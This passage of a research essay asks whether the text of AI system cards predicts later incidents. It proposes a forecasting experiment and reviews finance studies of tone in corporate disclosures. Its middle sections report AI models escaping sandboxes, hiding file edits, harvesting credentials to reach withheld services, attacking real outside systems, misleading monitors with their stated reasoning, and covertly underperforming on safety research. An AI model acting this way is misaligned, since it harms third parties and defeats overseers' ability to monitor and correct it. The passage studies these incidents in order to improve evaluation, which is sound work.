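There are not enough system cards for the leading models. Zhu counted twelve developers that had published safety rules for their most capable models. If each published four system cards a year, reaching 210 cards would take more than four years, and by then the first cards would describe obsolete models and tests. The cards would not be independent either. With 17 or 18 cards per developer and a resemblance of 0.2 between cards from the same developer, the correction for grouping reduces 210 cards to the equivalent of about 49.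 Giving each developer its own starting level in the equation removes some of the resemblance, but leaves little variation to compare if a developer's wording hardly changes from card to card.

Most of the hundreds of thousands of model cards on Hugging Face would not help with this test. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections. Few of the models they describe are likely to have an independent safety test or a confirmed incident.

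### A blind forecasting experiment

A more feasible approach is to give people different parts of the same reports and see who predicts better. People already know how to read, so researchers don't need thousands of reports to teach a program which passages matter. Every report also appears in every version, so differences between developers affect all the groups equally. The experiment could run as follows:

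1. Soon after a report comes out, write questions with a deadline and a clear rule for settling them. For example: "By 30 June 2027, will an outside evaluator publish a test in which this model complies with more than 5% of harmful requests?"
2. Prepare three versions of the report: scores only, text only with the scores removed, and both. Give every group the same neutral explanation of what each test measures.
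3. Assign readers to versions at random. A reader can see different versions for different reports, but never two versions of the same report.
4. Collect a probability for each question and store the answers where nobody can change them.
5. After the deadline, have someone who has not seen the forecasts settle each question.
6. Compare the groups' accuracy, using a method fixed before the forecasts came in.

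Hiding the developer's name would probably not work, because readers could recognise the house style. Telling every group the name is simpler. The experiment then measures what the text adds beyond the scores and the developer's reputation.

Readers who see both the scores and the text might also do better only because they spend longer on the task. To check this, a fourth group could receive the new scores with the text of the developer's previous report. If this group did as well as the group given the new text, the new text would have added no information specific to the model.

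The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a forecast p, it is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose there are 40 questions and 10 of the events happen. A reader who knew only this overall rate and answered 25% every time would score 0.1875. Each group sorts the questions into a riskier half and a safer half, and gives one probability for each half:

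| Group | Riskier 20: forecast and events | Safer 20: forecast and events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 35%, 7 events | 15%, 3 events | 0.1775 |
| Text only | 30%, 6 events | 20%, 4 events | 0.1850 |
| Both | 40%, 8 events | 10%, 2 events | 0.1650 |

For the group with both, the calculation is

(8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) / 40 = 0.165.

Adding the text to the scores improves the result by 0.1775 − 0.1650 = 0.0125. The text alone improves on the overall rate by only 0.0025. This could happen if the text consists mostly of caveats, which help a reader decide which scores to distrust but mean little to someone who has not seen the scores. The main comparison should be between "both" and "scores only", because a poor result for "text only" would not show that the text is useless.

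A gain of 0.0125 would be worth having. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores from another forecasting benchmark, on which the general public scored 0.121 and the best human forecasters scored 0.096. If the questions were comparable, the gain from the text would be about half the gap between those two groups.

But 40 questions are too few to establish a gain from reading the text. Suppose the text led readers to move four questions into the riskier half and four out of it, and only one of the eight came true, one that had been moved in. The 95% interval for the gain would then run from about −0.014 to 0.039, which includes zero. For 80% power, the researchers would need about 370 independent questions. Ten questions on each of 37 reports would not be enough, because the answers for the same report will be related. A realistic study might need 60 or more reports, or several rounds over two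 years. Adding readers would make each group's forecasts less noisy but would not increase the number of outcomes.

An effect has been hard to detect in similar comparisons. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents forecast the results of studies they had designed, and a model that had seen only the source paper and the written plans forecast the same results. The agents' additional knowledge did not measurably improve their forecasts. The difference in Brier scores was 0.006, with an interval that included zero. The average of six outside models' forecasts scored 0.179, which was better than the agents' 0.192. Averaging improves accuracy, so an experiment on reports should average the same number of readers' forecasts in every group.

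The Brier score also gives little reward for skill on rare events, which matter greatly for safety. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of events with a 5% chance. Always answering 5% scores 0.0475 on average, so even perfect foresight can improve the score by only 0.0475 per question. On coin-flip questions, a forecaster can gain as much by putting 55% instead of 50% on the right answer each time. Researchers should report results for rare events separately and add a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecaster for giving a near-zero probability to something that then happens.

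### Readers who already know the outcome

Using old reports whose outcomes are already known avoids a year's wait for results, but human readers may remember those outcomes, and knowing what happened makes it seem more likely in retrospect. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61% when told to judge with hindsight, and about 50% when told to judge as if they did not know it. The second figure suggests that people can correct for hindsight when asked to. But the experiment on reports depends on individual forecasts, and a correct average doesn't mean that each person has recovered the forecast they would have made without knowing the outcome.

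Language models cost little to run as readers, and a fresh copy can read each version of a report without having seen the others. But as in Lv's tests, a model's training data may reveal what happened later, and telling the model to ignore this does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only information from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions settled before their training ended than on questions settled afterwards, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem, since more than 98% of it contained no reference to later events.

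Part of that gap may have a cause other than memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that models legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended, so their forecasts should get worse as questions move further into the future. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after training, where the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Checking whether accuracy drops after the end of training therefore cannot prove that a model remembered outcomes or that it didn't.

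A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort the results. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give a 40% probability to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.6² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.3² = 0.09. Perfect recall would bring the score to 0, so the vague memory produces 75% of that improvement.

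In an experiment on reports, this error would not cancel out between the groups. A refusal rate alone may not be enough for a model to recall a particular incident, but a paragraph about a stolen access token could lead it to recall the news story that followed. The text would then seem to predict the incident when the model had only remembered it.

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure how much a model benefits from having seen the outcomes in training. One is to look for a sudden jump in error at the date when training ended, since without that benefit error should rise gradually. The other is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the outcomes. The model with the earlier training cutoff is the better choice as a reader anyway, provided it has no web access. For the newest reports, researchers can use any current model, but they will have to wait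 for the outcomes, as they would with human forecasters.

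## What later incidents show about the text of earlier reports

The forecasting experiment would take at least a year to produce results. In the meantime, we can look back at what developers and outside evaluators had written about the models involved in a series of incidents in 2026. This method is weaker than forecasting because of hindsight.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". It also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. Similarly, a more capable model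 can do more damage when it misbehaves, its methods are harder for users to follow, and people supervise it less because it usually does well.

A rate of misbehaviour alone would not show this, because it does not measure severity. If a model causes harm a fifth as often as its predecessor but does 20 times as much damage each time, it does four times as much damage per task on average.

Anthropic supported the warning with a list of incidents, all involving earlier versions of the model:

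- A simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox, a computer closed off from most of the internet, and to message the researcher running the test. It did so, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for.
- The model came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method. It then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate.
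- After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to change, it kept the edits out of the change history.
- It searched the memory of running programs for passwords and access tokens, and in several cases reached services that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.
- A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's.

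Anthropic reported very low rates of such behaviour. Early versions tried to conceal a forbidden act in less than 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, and attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. The rates use three different units, so readers can't compare them directly. Anthropic also said it had seen "a few dozen" significant incidents in internal use. It found no clear cover-ups in the final version.

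The card also explains why Anthropic's tests had missed the problem. The company did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated audits could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. A 24-hour alignment check before internal release also missed the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology took the warning seriously that month. Its *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urged policymakers to ask what a capable model might do with a difficult goal and weakly enforced limits, as well as what a criminal might ask of it.

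### The attacks that came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the three incidents found in that search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident from a set of records the original search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

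In all four incidents, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's computer after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task | January 2026 |
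| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Between April and July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Between April and July 2026 |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company | Between April and July 2026 |

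The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### Milder forms of the same conduct

In September, Anthropic identified two faults behind the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The company wrote that it had described "milder forms" of both in earlier system cards. Its example of recklessness was Mythos Preview's searches for credentials. Its example of biased reasoning was Claude Fable 5, which reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so this warning concerned the model behind the worst incident.

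Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The two statements are compatible, because a reader of the April card could have learned that Anthropic's strongest models sometimes ignored limits to complete a task, but nothing in its list of incidents would have led the reader to expect a model to spend many hours attacking strangers' systems.

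In hindsight, the most useful passage in the April card was probably the one about the limits of the audits. The incidents happened during sessions on networked computers that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, the setting that Anthropic had said it could not imitate well. But the passage described the gap only in general terms. Anthropic later realised that it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being simulated or real, and nobody could have worked out that combination from the card.

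Claims that earlier text contained a warning deserve some suspicion, because long cards describe many problems. If a card describes 40, and each has a 5% chance of resembling a given later incident by coincidence, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, since existing remedies seem more likely to work if the faults are familiar. An independent comparison would be more convincing. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to staff, who could share confidential information.

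The alignment scores before release had given only a faint signal. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Someone who knew about the choice would have had a specific reason to worry about how the model handled impossible tasks, which the small difference in scores did not give.

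### Which came first, the text or the incident

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but nobody found it until August. Anthropic's February system card for the model, its sabotage risk report and METR's March review of that report (METR, 2026) therefore could not take it into account. The April card for Mythos Preview can't count as a warning about the incident, because it came out afterward. If Anthropic had found the attack in January, it could have included it in the April card's list, and the list would have been considerably more alarming.

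The Mythos 5 attack probably also came before the model's card. Anthropic says that all four incidents happened in tests it regularly runs before release, and the card came out in June. The card rated the alignment risk "very low", and Anthropic raised that rating to "low" in August because of the incidents. Anthropic probably already had the evidence for that change in its files when it wrote the original rating.

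A study of reports and outcomes should record both when an incident happened and when it was discovered. An attack discovered after publication is a fair test of whether the report gave readers an accurate idea of the risk. If the attack happened before publication, it also shows that the authors hadn't searched their records well enough.

The April warning was about Mythos Preview, and none of the four incidents involved that model. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered the released version of Opus 4.6 more prone to unwanted acts than Mythos Preview but less dangerous overall. The incidents disclosed so far don't support the prediction that Mythos Preview posed the greatest risk. The prediction could still be right, because Anthropic had given the model to only a small number of partners and urged them not to use it where a reckless act could do damage that was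 hard to reverse. Mythos 5 fits well with the broader argument that a more capable model does more harm when it misbehaves.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In its July account, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. On this view, the models attacked real targets because they treated everything they could reach, "arguably reasonably", as part of a simulation.

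By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. To investigate, it gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each of the model's actions, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly treated them as real in its written reasoning only 1% of the time.

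Anthropic also edited the record at key points and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. However, it took harmful actions about as often as before. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

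The July account also reported, as a somewhat encouraging sign, that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed the episode from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Mythos 5's explanations also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The company's analysts had made a similar mistake in July.

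The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a single outside company built all four exercises, and concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 carried on after seeing strong evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the operational failure and the model's behavior both seem to have been necessary.

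Anthropic's interpretation of the three original incidents changed in about six weeks, although the transcripts stayed the same. A researcher who recorded outcomes in early August would probably have classified the incidents as operational failures and found no connection with earlier warnings about recklessness.

### Replaying the scenario with other models

To find out how other models would behave, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution was outside the permitted limits. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

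The newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but they don't seem to be better than the models before it. Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 22%, and Opus 5 in 31%. If each model had 150 runs, the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence of progress.

The text of the September assessment also needs checking against its numbers. For a separate set of tasks, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the assessment's chart gives a rate of 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in these tasks.

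Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute rates. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably have produced lower rates. Nobody knows how often a real user's task is impossible or leaves it unclear what the model may do. In every run with severe harm, the model had expressed the correct belief that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

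### The UK institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Four days later, AI agents in one of those evaluations began acting against real people and organisations. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

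Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, which occurred in ten of 122 test runs with several models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm.

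AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had switched off the developers' hacking safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The conditions made attacks possible, but they don't explain the differences between models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other models together did so in only one of their 79 runs.

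Public figures for this kind of conduct now differ by a factor of almost 20,000. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of the simulated exercises and acted without permission in 21% of AISI's runs. In Anthropic's July search, six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, led to a break-in. The runs searched involved several models, however, and most of the runs may never have reached the internet.

In October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed to the incident. The technical report behind this analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated repeats of the test. In these, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The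 researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

They therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This weakens one of Anthropic's caveats. If a model calls its targets fake regardless of the evidence, being right in a simulation does little to excuse its behaviour. But some models may have good reasons to believe the targets are fake, so the 31% and 33% for the newer models remain hard to interpret.

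According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations also disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness was the cause, a lower rate of attacks in the next system card would be weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

### When fewer visible faults are worse news

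Earlier text about OpenAI's models can also be checked against later incidents. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it commented on the model's conduct as well as the unreliable time-horizon figures. METR had seen the model cheat, and OpenAI had shared accounts of internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's accounts also indicated a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get round restrictions.

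METR found this reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that it would also notice something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use and being willing to share what it found. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

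Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 cases, but they catch only 20 cases for its successor. The successor may have misbehaved only 25 times while the monitors still caught 80% of cases, or it may have misbehaved 100 times and hidden most of them. Readers can't tell which happened from the number of detected cases alone. They also need to know how well the monitoring works, which METR noted outsiders can't check in a normal pre-release evaluation because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

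The following month, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. METR investigated it at OpenAI for six days, without payment, and published its findings on 26 August. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how the scoring program for ExploitGym, a hacking test, worked. This resembles the cheating METR had described in June, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to uncover hidden tests and answers.

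METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, which is a problem for any argument that relies on monitors reading transcripts. This does not refute METR's reassurance outright, because the reassurance was about OpenAI's monitoring of internal use, and the attack started in a test environment. The disclosure also covered several models, so it matches the June text more closely in developer and type of conduct than in model. AISI's July test is a closer match because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model took only two of the 19 actions.

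### What staff noticed about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported a problem that Sol essentially did not have. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some kinds of safety research. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

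The staff's observations and the measured gap are much stronger evidence together than separately. On their own, a few stories about invented obstacles could have been ordinary failures that people noticed because they were annoying, and a score of 10% could have meant that the tasks were hard. The comparison between matched tasks makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation, and the stories describe what the model was doing instead.

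The result is still open to interpretation. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. It objects to the model doing worse work without saying so, the kind of fault METR had feared would be hard to see.

### Warnings and outcomes in one table

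The cases can be sorted by whether the earlier text was a warning or a reassurance, and by whether the same kind of problem was later found. Each entry pairs a model with a type of behaviour, because the same report can contain a warning about one behaviour and a reassurance about another.

| | Trouble came to light | None among the incidents described here |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | GPT-5.6 Sol, breaking rules and restrictions: METR in June, then AISI's test in July | Mythos Preview, reckless acts: Anthropic in April |
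| | | GPT-6 Astra, attacks on outsiders: AISI in September, after simulations |
| **Reassurance** | Mythos 5, misalignment in general: "very low" risk in June, then two sets of attacks on outsiders | Mythos Preview, sabotage of safety research: AISI in April |
| | GPT-6 Astra, misalignment in general: "better aligned" at release, then covert underperformance | Opus 4.7, sabotage of safety research: AISI in April |

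Incidents followed one of the three warnings and two of the four reassurances. Taken literally, this would mean that readers should worry more about reassuring text than about warnings.

But the result depends on a single doubtful classification. Mythos 5 counts as a reassurance because of the verdict in its card. If we count Fable 5 reasoning its way into price-fixing as a warning about the same model, Mythos 5 moves to the top row. Trouble would then have followed two of four warnings and one of three reassurances, which reverses the conclusion. Other entries are debatable too. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging safety research on its own but continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

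The entries are also a poor sample. They were included because a warning or an incident attracted attention, so the many reassuring passages that nothing contradicted are missing. Without those cases, even a perfect record of warnings before incidents would mean little. If nine in ten recent cards describe some reckless act, about nine in ten incidents will follow such a description even if the descriptions have no predictive value. Which incidents are known also depends on who looked for them. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a developer that never searched would appear in the right-hand column.

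Selected cases can still disprove general claims. The Mythos 5 case shows that serious misconduct can occur despite a verdict of "very low" risk, and the Mythos Preview case shows that the text of a developer's report can include a warning that its alignment scores do not reflect. The cases can also suggest which passages a larger study should code separately, especially descriptions of settings that the tests could not imitate.

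Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 come closest to the pair of models needed to test whether a report's text adds information beyond its scores. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of both as "very low" when it published their cards, and their results on its alignment tests were generally comparable. So far, Mythos Preview has not caused more trouble than Mythos 5, though the April warning could have led readers to expect that it would. Mythos Preview's limited release may be part of the reason, and one pair of models can't settle the question.

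## How companies manage tone and how researchers detect it

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 the same rating for alignment risk, but its text about Mythos Preview was more worrying. Wording can differ because a company knows something that its scores don't show, or because it wants to make a particular impression. Finance researchers have tried to distinguish these two reasons in company announcements, where they can compare the wording with the company's accounts and later performance.

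### Computing abnormal tone

A company that has had a good year will naturally describe it in favourable words, so positive wording alone is not evidence of manipulation. To allow for this, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, first measured the tone of annual earnings press releases by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words and dividing the result by the total number of words. They used word lists that two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, had compiled for business documents in 2011.

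They then used the facts about each company to predict the tone of its release:

tone = a + b₁ × (fact 1) + … + b₁₃ × (fact 13) + residual

The 13 facts covered the company's performance (such as earnings, share return and whether it beat analysts' forecasts), risk (how much its earnings and share price fluctuated), complexity (how many lines of business and regions it had), size, age and prospects. The equation's prediction is the normal tone, and the abnormal tone is the actual tone minus that prediction. For example, a 1,000-word release with 20 positive words and 8 negative ones has a tone of 1.2%. If the equation predicts 0.4%, the abnormal tone is 0.8 percentage points.

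The sample was 14,475 releases from 1997 to 2007, with a separate equation for each year. The average tone was 0.43%, and the standard deviation of abnormal tone was 0.68 percentage points, so the release in the example would be unusually positive but not extreme.

The 13 facts explained only 4.4% of the variation in tone. The residual contains the other 95.6%, including private knowledge, spin, writers' habits and chance. Huang and colleagues found that a company's abnormal tone in one year did little to predict its abnormal tone in the next, which is some evidence against habit. But they tested each company separately, which can miss a house style that never changes.

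### Cheerful releases and later results

Huang and colleagues found that high abnormal tone came before worse results, the opposite of what we would expect if managers used warm words to share good news that accounting rules keep out of the figures. They controlled for current earnings, size and risk, and for accounting choices that managers can use to move profits between years. Companies with abnormal tone one standard deviation higher had earnings that were lower by 0.20% of assets a year later and by 0.41% three years later. The second figure is about 11% of a typical company's annual earnings. Cash flow was also lower, by 0.24% of assets after one year and 0.39% after three. The three-year results are less certain because they are significant only at the looser 10% level.

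Abnormal tone was also higher when managers had a reason to impress investors:

| Event | Increase in the odds for one standard deviation more abnormal tone |
|---|---|
| Earnings just match or beat last year's | 9.2% |
| Earnings just match or beat analysts' forecasts | 7.3% |
| The company corrects its accounts for irregularities within two years | 11.3% |
| The company sells a large amount of new shares in the next year | 9% |
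| The company makes a large acquisition in the next year | 10% |

Each of these could have an innocent explanation; perhaps optimistic managers both make more acquisitions and write more cheerfully. Stock options are harder to explain this way. An option lets a chief executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so the executive benefits if the share price is low that day. Abnormal tone was lower around large grants, and a decrease of one standard deviation was associated with 9.1% higher odds of a grant in the same year. Constant optimism would not explain why managers' tone was gloomier around grants. However, the data gave only the year of each grant, so some releases may have come out after the grant.

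Investors at first responded to cheerful wording as if it were good news. Over the three days around the announcement, returns were 0.59 percentage points higher for the tenth of releases with the highest abnormal tone than for the tenth with the lowest. Over the following 60 trading days they were 2.12 points lower, and over 120 days 3.84 points lower. Huang and colleagues concluded that managers had misled investors, who later corrected the mistake. But correcting that mistake would have removed only about 0.59 points. The much larger fall suggests that some of these shares were already overpriced before the release, or that abnormal tone partly reflects another weakness that the controls missed.

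The results also depend on the word list used to measure tone. With a list by another researcher, Henry, abnormal tone did not significantly predict later earnings or cash flow. With an adjusted version of a general list from Harvard, abnormal tone predicted both but did not significantly predict share returns. Most estimates still had the expected sign, so the finding is probably real, but it is weaker than the main results suggest.

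### Unexpected gloom on conference calls

Druz, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Tips and Tells from Managers*, computed a similar residual and found that it was an honest signal. They studied calls from 2004 to 2012 in which managers of S&P 500 companies presented quarterly results and answered analysts' questions. They used the company's recent performance and the chief executive's usual way of speaking to predict how negative the managers' words would be, and called the difference between the actual and predicted negativity the "tone surprise".

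When managers were gloomier than expected, later earnings tended to be lower and analysts disagreed more about the future. Unexpected cheerfulness was linked to higher earnings, but less strongly. Share prices moved in the direction of the surprise and tended to stay there, unlike the prices in the press release study.

The two studies therefore disagree about what the residual means. Wording that was more negative than the facts justified went with better later earnings in the press releases, but with worse later earnings on the calls. The difference between writing and speech can't be the whole reason, because Demers and Vega also studied written releases, more than 20,000 quarterly ones from 1998 to 2006. They found that unexpected optimism predicted further share price movements after the announcement, which Huang and colleagues describe as a positive relationship. Huang and colleagues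 point out that their own study used annual releases and nearly twice as many companies. Druz and colleagues also removed each chief executive's habitual style, which the press release study left in the residual. None of these explanations has settled the disagreement.

*When Managers Change Their Tone, Analysts and Investors Change Their Tune* (Druz, Petzev and colleagues, 2020) supports the finding about calls with a larger sample of 100,000 calls from 2003 to 2016. The study measured the change in managers' negativity since the previous quarter, controlling for the tone of the press release and of the analysts' questions. Increases in negativity strongly predicted lower earnings and greater uncertainty, while decreases only weakly predicted the opposite. Analysts and investors reacted in the right direction but not strongly enough, and a trading strategy that exploited this underreaction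 earned a risk-adjusted return of about 0.3% a month.

### Telling signal from spin

The most direct test of abnormal tone is to compare it with later results. Rahman (2017) explains in *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements* that abnormal tone is probably informative if good results follow cheerful wording, noise if the results are unrelated to it, and spin if the results are worse. Worse results show that the wording was misleading, but not that anybody meant to mislead, because a manager who was sincerely too optimistic would produce the same pattern. Evidence about incentives, such as the option grants, helps to distinguish deliberate spin from sincere optimism.

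The time until readers can check a claim may also matter. For *Discretionary Tone, Annual Earnings and Market Returns*, Rahman (2019) read 1,032 short trading updates from British companies, which had to publish one for the first quarter and one for the third. Rahman found that abnormal tone matched the year's earnings in the third-quarter updates but not in the first-quarter ones. Managers may be more careful when annual results that could embarrass them are only months away. But they also know more by then, so even honest managers would be more accurate in the third quarter.

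Most of this agreement came from negative statements. Bad news is generally more believable because managers usually benefit from making a good impression, and they give up that benefit when they report bad news. This doesn't hold when managers benefit from sounding pessimistic, as they do before an option grant. It could also fail to hold for AI developers. For instance, a company that sells protection against AI-assisted hacking might benefit from describing its model as dangerous.

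Unscripted speech can reveal things that managers would rather keep quiet. Druz and colleagues distinguish "tips", which managers give on purpose, from "tells", which slip out. In the larger study, changes of tone in managers' answers added information beyond what was in the press release, the prepared remarks and the analysts' questions. The prepared remarks also added information beyond the press release, so a script is not necessarily spin. Answers are not necessarily spontaneous either, since managers rehearse replies to likely questions and may save a hint for one of them so that it looks unplanned.

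Researchers can also compare how a company describes the same results in different places. Tabatabaei (2025) found in *Mixed Messages by Firms' Managers* that differences in tone between a company's press release and conference call predicted lower share returns. Readers of AI reports could compare a system card with the launch post from the same day or with staff interviews, although a launch post is an advertisement and will nearly always be more positive.

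### Changes from last year's text

Another method ignores whether words are positive or negative and measures how much a document has changed. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the corresponding reports a year earlier. They used four measures of similarity. One of these, cosine similarity, treats each document as a list of word counts, A and B:

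similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The numerator multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for length. A score of 1 means that the documents contain the same words in the same proportions. "The model rarely deceives users" and "The model often deceives users" share four of their five words, so their similarity is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. "The model misled the monitor" and "The monitor misled the model" score 1, although they mean opposite things.

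Such a crude measure can still be useful because companies repeat much of their text each year and usually have a reason when they change it. Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. Buying shares in the group with the smallest changes and betting against the group with the largest earned a risk-adjusted return of 0.34% to 0.58% a month. Sorting by changes to the risk section alone gave a return of 1.88% a month. Larger changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies.

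Changes mostly led to bad results because most were bad news. The researchers automatically classified 86% of changes as negative in sentiment, and the other 14% preceded gains. One likely reason for the imbalance is that shareholders who sue usually complain that a company hid bad news, so companies have more to fear from leaving out bad news than good news.

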